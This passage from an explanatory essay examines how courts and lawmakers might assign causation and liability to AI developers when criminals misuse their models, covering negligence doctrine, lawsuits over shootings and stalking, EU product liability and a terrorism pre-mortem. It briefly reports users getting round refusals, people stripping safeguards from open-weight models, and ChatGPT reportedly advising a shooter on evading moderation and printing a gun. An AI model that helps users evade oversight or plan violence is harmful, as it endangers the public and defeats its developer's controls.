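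Adding parties to the story also changed the ratings of those already in it. Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. In the story where the user asked only for money, the user's rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done nothing different. Carro and Lagnado connect this drop with earlier findings that people hold each party less responsible when an outcome is overdetermined. That explanation doesn't fit the story very well, because the hack needed both the model and the tool. The drop looks more like the problem with the Shapley rule, where each party's share depends on how many parties are counted. A company's lawyers could exploit this by describing the system as a long chain of separate components.

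These experiments don't show what people think of a careful developer, because the developer had done something wrong in every story that mentioned it. They also leave out whether the criminal could have used another company's AI. A new version could vary both, for instance by telling some participants that the company had trained its model to refuse and that the user had got round the refusals.

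### What a court asks about causation

In the United States, victims usually sue for negligence, which means carelessness that causes an injury. According to *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024), they must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached this duty, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. They must show that each of these points is more than 50% likely.

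Causation has two parts. The breach must be a but-for cause, meaning the injury would not have happened without it. This is the same counterfactual comparison used to define a training choice's effect, applied to one victim. The breach must also be a proximate cause, meaning its connection to the injury isn't too remote or unforeseeable for the law to hold the developer responsible.

Under the but-for test, a small change in displacement can take a developer from being liable for every loss to being liable for none. In the earlier example, lax training let 400 malicious attempts succeed on the developer's model. Stricter training would have refused 300 of them, and 90 of those would then have succeeded on another model. If each success has one victim, the stricter training would have saved 210 of the 400, or 52.5%. With no better evidence, all 400 could argue that the lax training more likely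 than not caused their loss, and all could win on this point. If 60% of refused criminals moved to the other model instead of 50%, the stricter training would have saved 192 victims, or 48%, and all 400 could lose, though the developer's effect would hardly have changed.

Courts do relax the test in some cases where each of several causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If two careless people start separate fires and the fires merge, American courts generally treat both as causes, since otherwise each person could avoid liability by blaming the other. Courts have also departed from the test when victims couldn't identify the maker of a product. In 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed women harmed by the drug DES to recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. A similar rule might suit untraceable open-weight models, although a developer's share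 of downloads is a poor measure of its share of misuse.

The fraudster's own decision may break the causal chain. Choi explained in 2024 that another person's intervening act can relieve a defendant of liability, and that developers may argue they couldn't have foreseen malicious prompts. But courts have sometimes found that an attacker's hijacking of a system was foreseeable. Choi thinks the developer's argument is stronger when someone else has retrained the model and it behaves very differently. Thousands of altered models are now available to download, however, so a developer that publishes weights can foresee that people will remove the refusals, though it may not foresee a particular crime.

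Choi is much less persuaded when developers blame the model for acting unpredictably, since releasing an unpredictable system without proper controls is itself careless. California has since gone further with AB 316, a law that took effect in January 2026. It bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the law does little to help a victim whose case is difficult because a criminal used the system to cause the harm.

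Criminal law usually requires more than carelessness. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, explains that people are generally guilty of helping someone else's crime only if they meant it to succeed, and that knowing about misuse isn't enough. It compares two American prosecutions. Managers at the website Backpage rewrote advertisements for prostitution to get them past moderation, and several of them went to prison or pleaded guilty. FedEx delivered drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite warnings, but it treated the pharmacies like its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case during the trial. A developer of a general chatbot is closer to FedEx, while someone who strips a model's safeguards and advertises the result for breaking into networks is closer to Backpage.

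The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in a 2023 civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*. Victims of terrorism had accused social media companies of aiding an attack by letting Islamic State use their services. The court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", a standard that a service open to everyone will rarely meet. But negligence claims don't require the developer to have wanted the crime.

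Liability can also discourage research that would reveal a danger. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best available basis for claims against developers, but warns that it gives them a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, because their findings may become evidence against them. He therefore wants government or independent experts to check the companies' work before harm occurs. It is a little reassuring that Carro and Lagnado's participants judged a company that never tested its AI about as harshly as one that ignored its test results, but a court would still need evidence of what the first company should have found.

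### Lawsuits over violence by users

No court appears to have decided whether a developer's training choice caused a user's crime. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of the cases against a chatbot developer to get furthest in court, concerned a teenager who killed himself after forming an attachment to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to continue, including claims that treated the app as a defective product. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI has since settled, so the case will not produce a verdict on causation. It also involved no criminal user, which makes it easier to connect the company with the harm.

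The lawsuits that most closely involve misuse concern two mass shootings. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say he had asked ChatGPT about where and when to attack and which weapon to use. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available online and had not encouraged the crime. This is a but-for defence, since it implies he could have learned the same things without ChatGPT. Its strength depends on which answers he used and how long it would have taken him to find them elsewhere.

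OpenAI has also told a federal judge that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. The company has invoked the constitutional protection of free speech as well, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that one victim's widow disputes that defense. If a judge accepts the argument about duty or the one about speech, the case could end before anyone examines how OpenAI trained the model.

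The other shooting has led to a dispute about a change to the model. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured dozens in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. Michigan Public (2026) reported in April that families had filed seven suits in San Francisco accusing OpenAI of negligence and of supplying a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT. The province is also suing, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

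OpenAI had closed her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence, and its staff had discussed telling the police but decided against it. She evidently kept using ChatGPT, because the two sides dispute the effect of an update that autumn. The families say the update made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI says that after several safety-focused replies she complained about the new version and said she would use other AI tools, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. These details come from a court filing unsealed in December 2026, as summarised by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

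If OpenAI's account is right, it describes what one real user did after a series of refusals, which no published study has done. It would support the view that refusals drive some people away. It would also be an example of displacement, and causation would then depend on what she obtained from the other tools. OpenAI chose this evidence for its own defence and accuses the families of quoting her conversations selectively. Mother Jones had reported that ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid OpenAI's moderation and how to make a gun with a 3D printer.

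The company also says that ChatGPT refused her more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. These counts show that the refusal training worked much of the time, but not what it prevented, because she kept trying and a single useful answer could have mattered more than all the refusals. To settle the dispute about the update, an expert could run each of her recorded requests several times through the versions from before and after it and compare the answers. The expert still couldn't know what she would have asked next if the answers had been different.

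Other claimants state the but-for claim more directly. A woman whose former boyfriend stalked her says he used GPT-4o to write false clinical reports about her. Her complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), alleges that the model let him produce them "at a volume and speed that would not otherwise have been possible". This is easier to defend than claiming he could never have written any of them, but OpenAI could still argue that another chatbot would have written them just as fast.

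### Laws that would change who pays

Some politicians want to avoid these difficulties by passing laws that make developers liable. Florida's attorney general has proposed heavy fines and payments to victims when a company's chatbot is involved in a crime, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI in the autumn of 2026. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

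Existing laws mostly regulate what developers do before any harm occurs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state can fine developers who break these rules, but the act doesn't give victims of misuse a new right to compensation.

The European Union has gone further on compensation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have to apply to new products from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. A manufacturer owes the same compensation for a defect even if someone else's act also contributed to the damage. Under a rule of that kind, a company in the fraud example could have to pay in full even if the Shapley calculation assigned it only a third of the responsibility. The victim would still have to prove that the model was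 defective, though courts may presume defectiveness or causation when proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it probably wouldn't cover the pensioner's stolen savings.

Making one party pay in full can be sensible even if it contributed little to the harm. In a fraud case, for example, the fraudster may have no money, while the model's developer can buy insurance and may be able to make the next fraud harder. This argument justifies liability by its effects on future behaviour, not by any party's measured share of the past harm. It may also support making the deployer or the bank pay instead, if they can prevent fraud more cheaply.

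### Predicting the first major attack

Most of these arguments begin after a harm, when people already have reasons to blame somebody else. Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and others tried to identify the important choices in advance in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which the Belfer Center published in October 2026. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two fictional scenarios. Counting distributors separately makes sense because a website that hosts altered models can make them easier or harder to find without having trained any of them.

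Casper explained the work in an interview with the Harvard Gazette (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). He predicts that a major event will probably involve either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model. An event counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage.

This prediction bears on who is responsible because it concerns the developer's choices. If the attackers instead used a closed model with strong safeguards, that would count against the idea that safeguards and private weights matter most. For the test to be fair, someone would have to decide beforehand which closed models have poor safeguards, because after an attack almost any model that helped the attackers will seem badly protected.

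If the prediction comes true, it will be weaker evidence. Many models are open-weight or poorly protected, so there might be, say, an 80% chance that the attackers would use one even if safeguards made no difference to anyone's success. The prediction's success could then raise the odds that safeguards matter by a factor of 1.25 at most. Attackers may also prefer open-weight models for privacy, in which case the decision to publish the weights would matter but the refusal training might not.

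Investigators who know only which model the attackers used can't tell whether the attack depended on its developer's decision to publish it. They could learn more by tracing what the attackers tried first. If closed models repeatedly refused and an altered open-weight model then helped, that would suggest that the closed models' safeguards worked and that publication mattered. Investigators would also need to find out whether another open-weight model could have given the same help. If so, the developer of the model used might not have been able to prevent the attack alone. Otherwise, its decision to publish might have been necessary for the attack.
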